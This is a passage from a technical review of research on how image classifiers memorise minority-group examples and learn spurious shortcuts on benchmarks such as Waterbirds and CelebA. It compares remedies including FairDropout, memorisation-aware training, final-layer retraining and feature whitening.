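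Zeroing the two channels ranked highest by gradient changed training accuracy for landbirds on water, a minority group, by 11.96 points, equivalent to 22 of the group's 184 photographs. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.15 points in either majority group. For the magnitude ranking, the effect was also measured on test photographs. The table gives the absolute size of each change in percentage points.

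| Channels zeroed | Photographs | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 1.00 | 4.90 | 3.57 | 0.38 |
| | Test | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Training | 0.57 | 3.07 | 7.15 | 0.18 |
| | Test | 1.51 | 2.48 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Training | 0.94 | 1.63 | 10.72 | 0.28 |
| | Test | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The results for waterbirds on land fit memorisation well. Zeroing three channels changed the predicted class of about six of the 56 training photographs, but only about two of the 642 test photographs. The results for landbirds on water fit less well, since zeroing three channels affected test photographs slightly more than training photographs. On CelebA, zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by at most 4.9 points for any other group.

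You et al. also searched each layer separately for the channels that mattered most to the minority groups. They found these channels in several early layers of the network, and the last few layers did not stand out.

The network in this experiment had not memorised much. It correctly classified only 88 of the 184 training photographs of landbirds on water and 39 of the 56 of waterbirds on land. For both groups, its accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher in training than in testing. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 classified all of these training photographs correctly.

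A simpler explanation for part of the result is that minority photographs lie close to the decision boundary, so almost any damage to the network moves some of them across it. Zeroing channels picked at random would test this. You et al. tried random weights and random noise, but on the same top-ranked channels. The test photographs provide some evidence against the simpler explanation, because new minority photographs should also lie close to the boundary, yet the new photographs of waterbirds on land hardly moved.

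Kumar's experiment, which alters the photographs rather than the network, has a similar weakness. Blurring the Waterbirds training photographs flipped the prediction for about 70% of each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The blur removed fine detail but kept the broad colours of the scene. A network that had properly learned to recognise a gull by its bill would also change its answer when the bill disappeared and the forest remained, so the flips alone do not show memorisation. The result also comes from one dataset and one training run.

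### Retraining one layer without the memorised examples

The idea of tracing memorisation to single channels came from work on wrong labels. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that networks do not memorise mainly in their last few layers. Earlier researchers had thought they did, which would have favoured final-layer retraining. Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of the images in several small image collections a random wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorising it, and trained networks until they fitted nearly all the images.

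They then reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its initial weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining used none of those labels, so the information must have been in the frozen layers.

This is effectively final-layer retraining, and it shows that a new last layer can reproduce memorised answers. The result is consistent with the feature-shift explanation, in which training moves a memorised example's features towards its labelled class. A new layer that separates the classes then classifies the example as the old one did.

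If the wrong labels come back after a layer is retrained, that layer was not needed to store them. But Maini and colleagues point out that the labels' failure to return doesn't prove the layer stored them. It may have, or the retraining may have found another solution.

Changing the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, these channels were scattered over many layers.

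Minority examples, unlike mislabelled ones, have correct labels. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, and learning to recognise it helps the network recognise other waterbirds. Maini and colleagues found that mislabelled and correctly labelled images pushed each layer's weights in nearly opposite directions for most of the time the network was memorising. There is no reason to expect so sharp a conflict between gulls in forests and gulls at sea. When they repeated the retraining test with unusual but correctly labelled images, the network again classified those images correctly after any one layer had been retrained without them. This result is harder to interpret because a network can predict a correct label without having memorised the image.

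The same test would be easy to run on Waterbirds. After refitting the final layer on held-out photographs, one could compare its accuracy on the training set's 56 photographs of waterbirds on land with its accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. A large gap would show directly that the memorisation is in the frozen features.

### Fine-tuning against a damaged copy

You and colleagues went on to ask whether interfering with the critical channels during training would reduce test errors. Their method starts from a network that has had 40 epochs of ERM. At the start of each further epoch it makes a copy with the top 0.01% of channels set to zero, which for a ResNet-50 means two or three. The intact network and the copy each process a differently cropped and rotated version of the same photograph. The training loss is

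*L* = *L*_contrast + 0.2 *L*_squared

The contrastive term is small when the two feature vectors for one photograph are alike and those for different photographs differ. The squared term measures errors on the labels. If the network needs channels that the copy lacks to represent a gull in a forest properly, the two feature vectors differ, and training pushes the network to use other channels as well. The method trains without group labels but uses them on the validation set to choose the best epoch.

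| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Channels ranked by gradient | Channels ranked by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

These gains are sizeable but weak evidence that memorisation in those channels caused the errors. Zeroing the channels without further training changed test accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which changes much else. Replacing the squared term with the usual cross-entropy loss cut the Waterbirds gain from 16.9 points to 7.3. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 20 left the network nine points worse than ERM. The reported comparisons omit the obvious control, which is to run the same fine-tuning with an undamaged copy or with random channels removed.

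### How memorised exceptions protect a bad rule

Bayat and colleagues make a clearer causal argument with a simplified cow-and-camel model, in which removing the noise specific to each example prevents memorisation and changes nothing else. In their simulation, the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples.

Without the noise, ERM first learned the spurious feature and fitted the majority. The remaining loss came from the minority, and the model could reduce it only by moving weight to the core feature, so it ended up classifying both groups correctly. With the noise, the model also reached perfect training accuracy, but it used the noise to fit the minority and misclassified new minority examples.

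Their theorem describes both outcomes for a linear model with a vanishing penalty on large weights and a growing training set. If the noise shrinks to zero, accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. If it doesn't, and the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough, the probability that the model's answer simply matches the spurious attribute approaches 1. (The first result also requires a core feature with practically no noise of its own, since no classifier could otherwise be perfect.)

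A small calculation in the style of the earlier ones shows why the noise matters. Suppose the core feature equals the label exactly, the spurious feature is γ times as large, and the noise vectors are at right angles with squared length *s*². Suppose also that there are far too many majority examples to memorise. Let the core feature contribute *c* to the score of a majority example and the spurious feature 1 − *c*, so that every majority example scores exactly 1. A minority example then scores 2*c* − 1 and falls short of 1 by 2(1 − *c*), which the classifier has to make up by memorising. The squared length of the weights is

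*c*² + *K*(1 − *c*)², where *K* = 1/γ² + 4*n*_min/*s*²

This is smallest at *c* = *K*/(1 + *K*), and a new minority example then scores

(*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1)

With γ = 5, *s*² = 100 and ten minority examples, *K* is 0.44 and the score is −0.39, so the classifier gets new minority examples wrong. With 100 minority examples, *K* is 4.04 and the score is +0.60. The score becomes positive at 24 examples. If *s*² is close to zero, memorising requires such large weights that the classifier uses the core feature however few minority examples there are.

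In the 2020 theory of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, a model favours the background only if the core feature is noisy. Here the core feature is perfectly accurate but small, which may be closer to how a real network encodes a bird. Delzer and Bender saw something similar in trained networks, where minority accuracy fell most steeply when the distracting feature was very simple, such as the opacity of a watermark, and less when it was a person's gender.

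Memorising doesn't always stop a model from learning a better rule, though. In a regression task with errors in the targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the size of the noise features. When these were small, the model learned the true curve and used the noise features only to fit the errors, which didn't harm its predictions on new data. When they were ten times as large, the model learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest. Finding that a network has memorised examples therefore doesn't show whether it would have learned a better rule without memorising them.

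### Training with held-out predictions

The remedy that Bayat and colleagues propose is memorisation-aware training (MAT). It changes the loss on each training example according to how well a network does on that example without having trained on it. To get these predictions, they split the training set into random halves and train a network on each, deliberately strengthening its reliance on the easy rule. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half. A calibration step turns the predictions into a probability *p*_ho for every possible label, using how often each prediction goes with each true label. The main network, whose outputs are *f*(*x*), trains on the loss

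ℓ(softmax(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + log *p*_ho(· | *x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)

With two classes, let *m* be the network's own score for the correct side and *p* the held-out probability of the correct label. The loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−*m* − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))))

A gull at sea might have *p* = 0.9. Its loss is only 0.11 when *m* is zero, because the easy rule already favours the correct class. For a gull in a forest with *p* = 0.1, the loss when *m* is zero is 2.30, and the network has to raise *m* to 4.4 to reduce it to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the network much more strongly to learn whatever the easy rule misses than to learn the background again.

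The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the last three rows nobody used group labels, even to choose a model.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned with group labels | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT, tuned with group labels | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| ERM | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| Group DRO on inferred groups | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
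| MAT | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

In the table, group DRO uses groups inferred from the same kind of held-out mistakes. It performs about as well as MAT on three datasets and better on CivilComments. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding the minority examples and giving them more influence, which again raises the question of group balance.

Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each Waterbirds training photograph affects the network's prediction for that same photograph, which is close to Feldman's measure of memorisation. Under ERM, the values were clearly higher for minority photographs than for majority ones. Under MAT, they were lower overall and similar across groups. Memorisation therefore fell as worst-group accuracy rose, but the lower values could be a result of better learning rather than its cause, because a network that has learned to recognise birds depends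 less on any single photograph.

MAT would probably also stop working if training continued indefinitely. In a demonstration with 100 points, Bayat and colleagues show that reweighting ends at the maximum-margin classifier, while shifting the scores leads to a different one. But the shift in that demonstration grows with the length of the weight vector, while the shift in the MAT loss is fixed. For a well-fitted example, a fixed shift has the same effect as multiplying the loss by (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 9 for the gull in the forest. By the earlier argument about reweighting, it should eventually stop affecting the final classifier. In the benchmark experiments they stopped training when validation accuracy no longer improved, so the problem may not arise in practice.

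### Choosing data by how hard it is to fit

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses signs of memorisation to decide which training data to keep. The method first trains a network for a tenth of the usual time, giving extra weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss, so that the network learns mostly the spurious feature. It then trains a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its outputs, much as in MAT. Each example is scored by its average loss over the training of each network, which approximates Feldman's memorisation value with less compute. The two scores are meant to measure how hard the background and the bird are to learn, respectively.

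A clustering step selects the examples that were hard for the first network, most of which should be from minority groups. The method keeps these and fills the remaining places with other examples chosen by their second score. An ordinary ERM network then trains on the selection. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 10% of the data. Besides Waterbirds, the datasets are coloured handwritten digits, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors (MetaShift), and cars against city or country backgrounds (UrbanCars).

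| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the data | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| All minority examples first, then random ones | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The third row uses true group labels to select examples. On Waterbirds, 10% of the data is about 480 images and there are 240 minority images, so the selection is half minority and half majority. The UrbanCars selection is split the same way. On both datasets the scores do about as well as the labels, which suggests that the scores work mainly by balancing the groups. The MetaShift comparison is unfair to the labels, because 10% of the data is 180 images and there are 300 minority images. The selection therefore has no majority images and probably teaches a reversed shortcut. With 20%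 of the MetaShift data, the labels gave 80.8% and the scores 76.9%.

The coloured digits are the best evidence that something besides balance matters. Minority examples are so rare there that all of them together make up only about 5% of the selection. Fazla and Hashemi kept the true minority examples and used the second score to fill the rest of the selection with easily recognised digits. Accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 71.7% when the rest were chosen at random, although the random choice varied by 14 points between runs. This agrees with the theory of the maximum-margin classifier, in which larger weights are needed to rely on a core feature that is ambiguous in some majority examples.

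None of this blocks memorisation. To keep the number of training steps constant, the final Waterbirds network was trained for 3,000 passes over its 480 photographs. That gave it ample opportunity to memorise them, though weight decay was strong, and it still reached 91.9%. Fitting a small set thoroughly seems to do little damage when the set is balanced and the extractor starts from good pretrained features.

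### Confining memorisation to channels that are later removed

Example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues invented to deal with wrong labels, comes closest to removing memorisation from a real network. It divides a layer's outputs into general channels, which are always on, and memorising channels. Each training example gets a fixed random set of memorising channels, which are on only when the network trains on that example. At test time all the memorising channels are off.

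Suppose the layer has 1,000 channels, of which 200 are general channels used by every photograph and 800 are memorising channels. If each photograph is assigned 20% of the memorising channels, it uses about 160 of them and shares about 32 of those with any other given photograph. Details peculiar to one photograph should end up in its memorising channels, because most other photographs don't use those channels and so don't overwrite them. Patterns that many photographs share can be learned in the general channels.

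When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were wrong, switching off the memorising channels reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network of comparable size both still fitted over 99% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active channels was not enough to prevent memorisation.

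Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the technique to minority groups and called it FairDropout. They first checked whether channels tied to individual blond men affect predictions on new photographs. For each of 100 blond men in the CelebA training set, they removed channels one by one until the network's prediction for him changed, while trying to preserve its predictions for other people. This took fewer removals for blond men than for people from other groups. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels tied to one blond man also raised worst-group accuracy on the test set. That is a more direct link to test errors than You and colleagues found, although there is no matching test figure for channels tied to the other groups.

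In a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA with a FairDropout layer after the third residual block, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at around 45% with the memorising channels on, as it does under ERM. With those channels off, the same network reached around 80%. Only the channels changed, so this is the strongest evidence that what a network stores in them can cause errors on new minority examples. The comparison is imperfect because a test photograph has no memorising channels of its own and neither setting exactly matches the training conditions.

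The method's performance depends on its settings. With a smaller share of memorising channels per example, CelebA worst-group accuracy was 71.7% when 20% of the channels were general and 56.1% when half were. Nanfack and Belilovsky also tuned the layer's position for each dataset. In the image networks, the layer sits between residual blocks, and in BERT it sits just before the classifier, sometimes after an extra linear layer.

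### Retraining the final layer after FairDropout

Of the studies that try to block minority memorisation, only the FairDropout study directly tests final-layer retraining. Nanfack and Belilovsky applied DFR to networks trained with FairDropout and compared the results with published ones for DFR on ERM networks. They retrained on validation data, balancing classes instead of groups because the benchmark withholds group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent, and the last dataset consists of chest X-rays with groups defined by race and gender.

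| | CelebA | MetaShift | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 82.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| FairDropout | 75.6 | 85.9 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| ERM, then DFR | 73.7 | 81.4 | 89.0 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| FairDropout, then DFR | 77.6 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 71.8 | 70.3 |

FairDropout beat ERM on all five datasets, with gains ranging from 2.0 points on the X-rays to 20.2 on Waterbirds. Refitting the final layer on FairDropout features also beat refitting it on ERM features, by 8.0 points on MultiNLI, 6.3 on MetaShift, 3.9 on CelebA and 3.2 on the X-rays, but only 0.9 on Waterbirds. Both sets of ERM results come from an earlier benchmark that used the same software, so small differences may not be meaningful.

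The final layer was retrained on held-out data. The extractor had trained on neither these examples nor the test examples, so training could not have shifted one set of features relative to the other. Memorised features in the retraining data therefore cannot explain why FairDropout helped. It may have made the extractor represent the core feature more strongly.

The results across datasets fit that reading. On Waterbirds, where balancing the classes also balances the groups, an ERM extractor worked almost as well as a FairDropout one. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the smallest group stays rare after class balancing, so the new layer can still lower its training loss by using the shortcut, and better features help more.

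Testing whether memorisation makes seen examples less useful for retraining would require refitting the final layer of both ERM and FairDropout networks, once on examples from their own training set and once on held-out examples. If memorisation is the cause, the gap in performance between the two retraining sets should be much smaller with FairDropout than with ERM.

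## Whether earlier layers keep what the final layer's features lose

One can also freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to the output of an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found that this often works better than refitting the final layer. (OOD means "out of distribution", for test data that differ from the training data.) On CelebA the gain was 26 points when they reused the network's own training data, but most of it disappears when the retraining examples are new and balanced. They suggest that the final-layer features are "over-specialized to the training distribution", possibly because the network memorised its minority examples, but other evidence makes memorisation an unlikely main cause of the 26-point gain.

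### What "over-specialised" can mean

The core feature could be missing from the final-layer features, present but weak compared with the spurious feature, or mixed with details of individual training examples. Each problem would need a different remedy.

Networks do discard information. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to recognise the shape, texture or colour of simple objects, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each property from the upper layers. The classifier read properties the task didn't need less accurately than it did from an untrained network, though still better than chance. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in one network the classifier read shape less accurately from two upper layers than it had before training. If the core feature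 is missing altogether from the final layer's features, the remedy is to use an earlier layer that still has it, or a different feature extractor.

However, complete loss seems to require an almost perfect shortcut. Refitting failed in the experiment with digits above vehicles, but when Kirichenko and colleagues let the digit mismatch the label in 1% of the training examples, a refitted layer identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits.

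*Freeze then Train* analyses the case of a weak core feature, using a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. The core feature determines the label up to noise with variance η²_core. In training, the spurious feature is the label plus noise with variance η²_spu, and in testing only the noise remains. The best weights for the training data give the core feature a share of

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

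Suppose the network can learn only one feature, which mixes the two in these proportions, and the core signal has a variance of 1. Refitting the final layer can only rescale the mixture, so it amplifies the spurious noise along with the core signal. With η²_core = 0.1 and η²_spu = 0.4, α is 0.8 and the refitted layer recovers 98% of the variance in the core signal. Swapping the two noise levels lowers α to 0.2 and the recovered share to 38%.

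By this reasoning, Waterbirds is a favourable case, because the bird always determines the label and the background mismatches the label 5% of the time. When the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, *Freeze then Train* recommends freezing some features learned without labels before ERM can replace them. If the core feature is weak but has its own direction in feature space, rescaling the features may be enough.

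In the feature-shift account, the problem is that the features carry details of individual training examples, and the direct remedy is to retrain on new examples. Using an earlier layer's features would help only if those details enter the features in late layers. You et al. found the channels that mattered most to minority groups in several early layers, so going back a layer or two may not avoid those channels.

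### Comparing one layer with another

Uselis and Oh took existing ERM networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. They did this once with the original training set, which kept its group imbalance, and once with group-balanced held-out data. They also used held-out data with group labels to choose which earlier layer to use. The last column is for a harder version of CelebA with several spurious features.

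| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CelebA, several spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, skewed data: final-layer features | 79.4 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| Seen, skewed data: best earlier layer | 87.1 | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| New, balanced data: final-layer features | 92.9 | 88.6 | 76.4 |
| New, balanced data: best earlier layer | 93.0 | 89.7 | 79.6 |

With new, balanced data, the earlier layers add almost nothing on Waterbirds and about one point on CelebA. They add three points when there are several spurious features.

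An earlier result counts against memorisation as the main explanation for the large gains on seen data. If memorised details in the final-layer features were the main problem, refitting on skewed data that the network had never seen should also have helped. LaBonte and colleagues tried this on CelebA and got 45.4%. They fitted the layer differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 45.4% and 82.0%. It seems more likely that gender dominates the earlier layers less. Hair colour is a simple visual property, and a network may represent it clearly well before its last layer.

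On Waterbirds, the gain seems to have little to do with earlier training. The layer just before the final-layer features already gave 86.7% on seen data. In Uselis and Oh's list of ResNet layers, the only step between the two is an average over image positions, which has no trained weights. So the gain must come from keeping the positions separate, or from how a classifier fits 100,352 numbers instead of 2,048. On CelebA, a layer much further back reached 80.6%, so the difference there involves trained layers.

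Uselis and Oh also measured how far each group's features differ between training and testing. Let *D* be the average squared distance between the feature vectors of two sets of photographs from the same group. Their score is

sensitivity = |1 − *D*(train, test) / *D*(train, train)|

A score of zero means that test photographs are as far from the training photographs as the training photographs are from each other. On both versions of CelebA, minority groups had higher scores than majority groups, especially in the final-layer features. This adds to the evidence of a feature shift, which Kirichenko and colleagues had plotted only for Waterbirds. But averaging over positions can itself raise the score, because it reduces differences between individual photographs while preserving any shift the whole group shares. The final-layer features may therefore look more shifted than those of the layer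 before, even if training affected both equally.

The advantage of earlier layers was largest when new examples were scarcest. With at most 3% of the balanced held-out data, they led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds (about 16 photographs) and 3.4 points on CelebA (about 22). However, the choice of layer relied partly on the other 97%, so someone with only 16 photographs couldn't expect to reproduce this result.

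### Selecting features from all the layers

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, let the classifier draw on every layer at once. They borrowed the selection method from Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, who had developed it for adapting pretrained networks to new tasks. After ordinary training, it works as follows:

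1. Join the features from all the layers into one long vector.
2. Fit a linear classifier to group-balanced validation data with the penalty Σᵢ‖*W*ᵢ‖, where *W*ᵢ holds the weights from feature *i* to all the classes. This "group lasso" pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.
3. Rank the features by ‖*W*ᵢ‖ and keep a fixed percentage from the top.
4. Fit a new classifier to the selected features, again on balanced validation data.

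The table shows worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on final-layer features | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 67.3 ± 2.6 |
| DFR on selected features from all layers | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

Only the CelebA gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it is hard to attribute to the extra layers. Hameed and colleagues trained the CelebA extractor for 20 epochs when they used all the layers and for 6 when they used only the last, and they tuned the new method further. Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% with final-layer features alone. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, a result Hameed and colleagues describe as "very close" to DFR.

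Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues ran the selection on unbalanced data, it chose more features from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Delzer and Bender found something similar when they clustered explanations of a network's decisions to find its shortcuts. A very simple shortcut was clearer at an intermediate layer, while on most other datasets the last or second-to-last set of features worked best. Adding early layers can therefore bring in both more shortcuts and more core information.

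It also gives retraining more features to overfit when the retraining set is small. With 532 balanced Waterbirds photographs and features that are pure noise, about one of 2,048 features would by chance have a correlation with the label above 0.15 in either direction, compared with about 54 of 100,352. A selection step that uses the same photographs as the final fit can't separate these from useful features. This may have contributed to the drop on Waterbirds, but no experiment isolated the cause.

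More features don't always do harm, though. On small photographs with added noise and blur, Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 features. The best earlier layer reached 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for the final layer, so its advantage didn't depend on having more features. Hameed and colleagues report that balanced data helped only if the network had never trained on that data, so access to earlier layers evidently didn't remove the need for new examples.

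### DFR on medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign in photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refitted the final layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced validation data.

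| Accuracy (%) | Original layer | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one on which the original layer was least accurate. By the usual definition, it rose to only 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

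The new layer was 12.8 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, so these accuracies don't show it treating a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Even the original layer was no less accurate on malignant lesions with a pasted patch, so its errors may have had more to do with the shortage of malignant images, which made up 12% of the training set. The 98.6% may also come from a new shortcut. Pasted patches appeared only on malignant lesions, in both the retraining and the test images, so traces of the pasting would have been enough to identify the label.

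Maps of the image regions that influenced the layer's decisions show that it still used the patches in some photographs. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds, and the remaining features mostly responded to the lesion. Le and colleagues traced the patches' influence to individual features that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when one was present. A final layer that gives such a feature any weight uses both kinds of information. More retraining examples might lead the layer to avoid those features, but they can't separate the two signals within a single feature.

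The maps cover a few chosen images. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate, and they caution against generalising from this dataset. They don't measure how many errors the mixed features caused.

### Whitening the features before refitting

Even when the core feature has its own direction, a linear classifier may give it too little weight because other directions vary more. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) propose correcting this by rescaling the features. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features, such as a refitted final layer. Whitening subtracts the mean, finds the uncorrelated directions along which the features vary, and divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1.

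Let λ_k be the original variance along direction *k*, and *v*_k the weight that a classifier gives that direction in whitened units. The squared length of the same classifier in the original units is

‖*w*‖² = Σ_k *v*_k² / λ_k

The maximum-margin classifier minimises the squared length of its weight vector, so it favours directions with large variance, which need less weight to change the score by a given amount. Suppose the background direction has a standard deviation of 5 and the bird direction 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the background needs a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared length, and the bird needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. The bird adds 25 times as much, regardless of how well the background predicts the label. After whitening, both add 1. An L2 penalty creates the same preference, which whitening also removes.

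Standardising each feature separately, as DFR does, isn't enough because it leaves the features correlated. If a hundred standardised features all measure the background, together they form a direction with a variance of about 100. Whitening removes the correlations and reduces that variance to 1.

After whitening, the squared length is proportional to the average squared score on the training examples. Minimizing it while keeping every score at least 1 therefore favors scores close to 1. An accurate core feature can produce such scores for all the groups at once, while the spurious feature pushes the scores of majority and minority examples in opposite directions.

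Holstege and colleagues prove a version of this for data much like those in the cow-and-camel model, with more noise features than examples and both numbers growing. In one of their settings, where the spurious feature is as large and as reliable as in that model's simulation, their formulas give a new minority example an average score of about 0.95, with 0.97 from the core feature and −0.02 from the spurious feature. The result doesn't depend on how large the spurious feature is.

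They then refitted the final layers of fine-tuned networks on the original training data, balancing the classes but using no group labels, even for tuning. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the raw features and by 23.6 over standardised ones. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where they suspect that negation words aren't a large-variance feature. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds. Their Waterbirds validation set was as skewed as the training set and had just 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subsample contained 52 photographs instead of the usual 532, which left DFR more room for improvement.

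Whitening is risky because it magnifies directions with very little variance, the same directions that Wang and Zhang's layers used to fit wrong labels. The risk is greatest when the numbers of features and examples are about equal, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample. Plain whitening did poorly under this condition in the synthetic experiment. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them, but the adjustment made no significant difference on the real datasets.

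Whitening also doesn't fix memorised details. In the earlier three-feature example, the layer that misclassified new waterbirds on land gave every seen bird a score of exactly 1. Whitening leaves that solution unchanged because the scores are already equal. The gains on seen data therefore suggest that much of the problem on Waterbirds came from a dominant background direction.

### How good the final-layer features already are

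Izmailov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that final-layer features are good enough. They trained networks with ERM, group DRO and two kinds of reweighting, on six datasets that included satellite images and chest X-rays. After DFR, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points. The length of training also made little difference to accuracy after DFR. If fitting the training set more closely destroyed the core feature, longer training should have lowered that accuracy. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks as training went on.

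All these tests used balanced held-out data. They are good evidence that the core feature is rarely missing or too weak to use, but they can't show whether training distorted the features of the training examples. DFR seldom improved on the original final layer for chest X-rays, perhaps because that layer already weighted the features well.

Results on Waterbirds are weak evidence about how training changes features, because so much of the learning happens in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the final layer of ConvNeXt Large, an image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0% when the rest of the network had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when it had.

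The choice of network mattered more than the choice of layer. After DFR, a ConvNeXt Large with further pretraining on the standard ImageNet reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, about four points above a ResNet-50 on each. Using the ResNet-50's best earlier layer on the same kind of balanced, held-out data added about one point at most.
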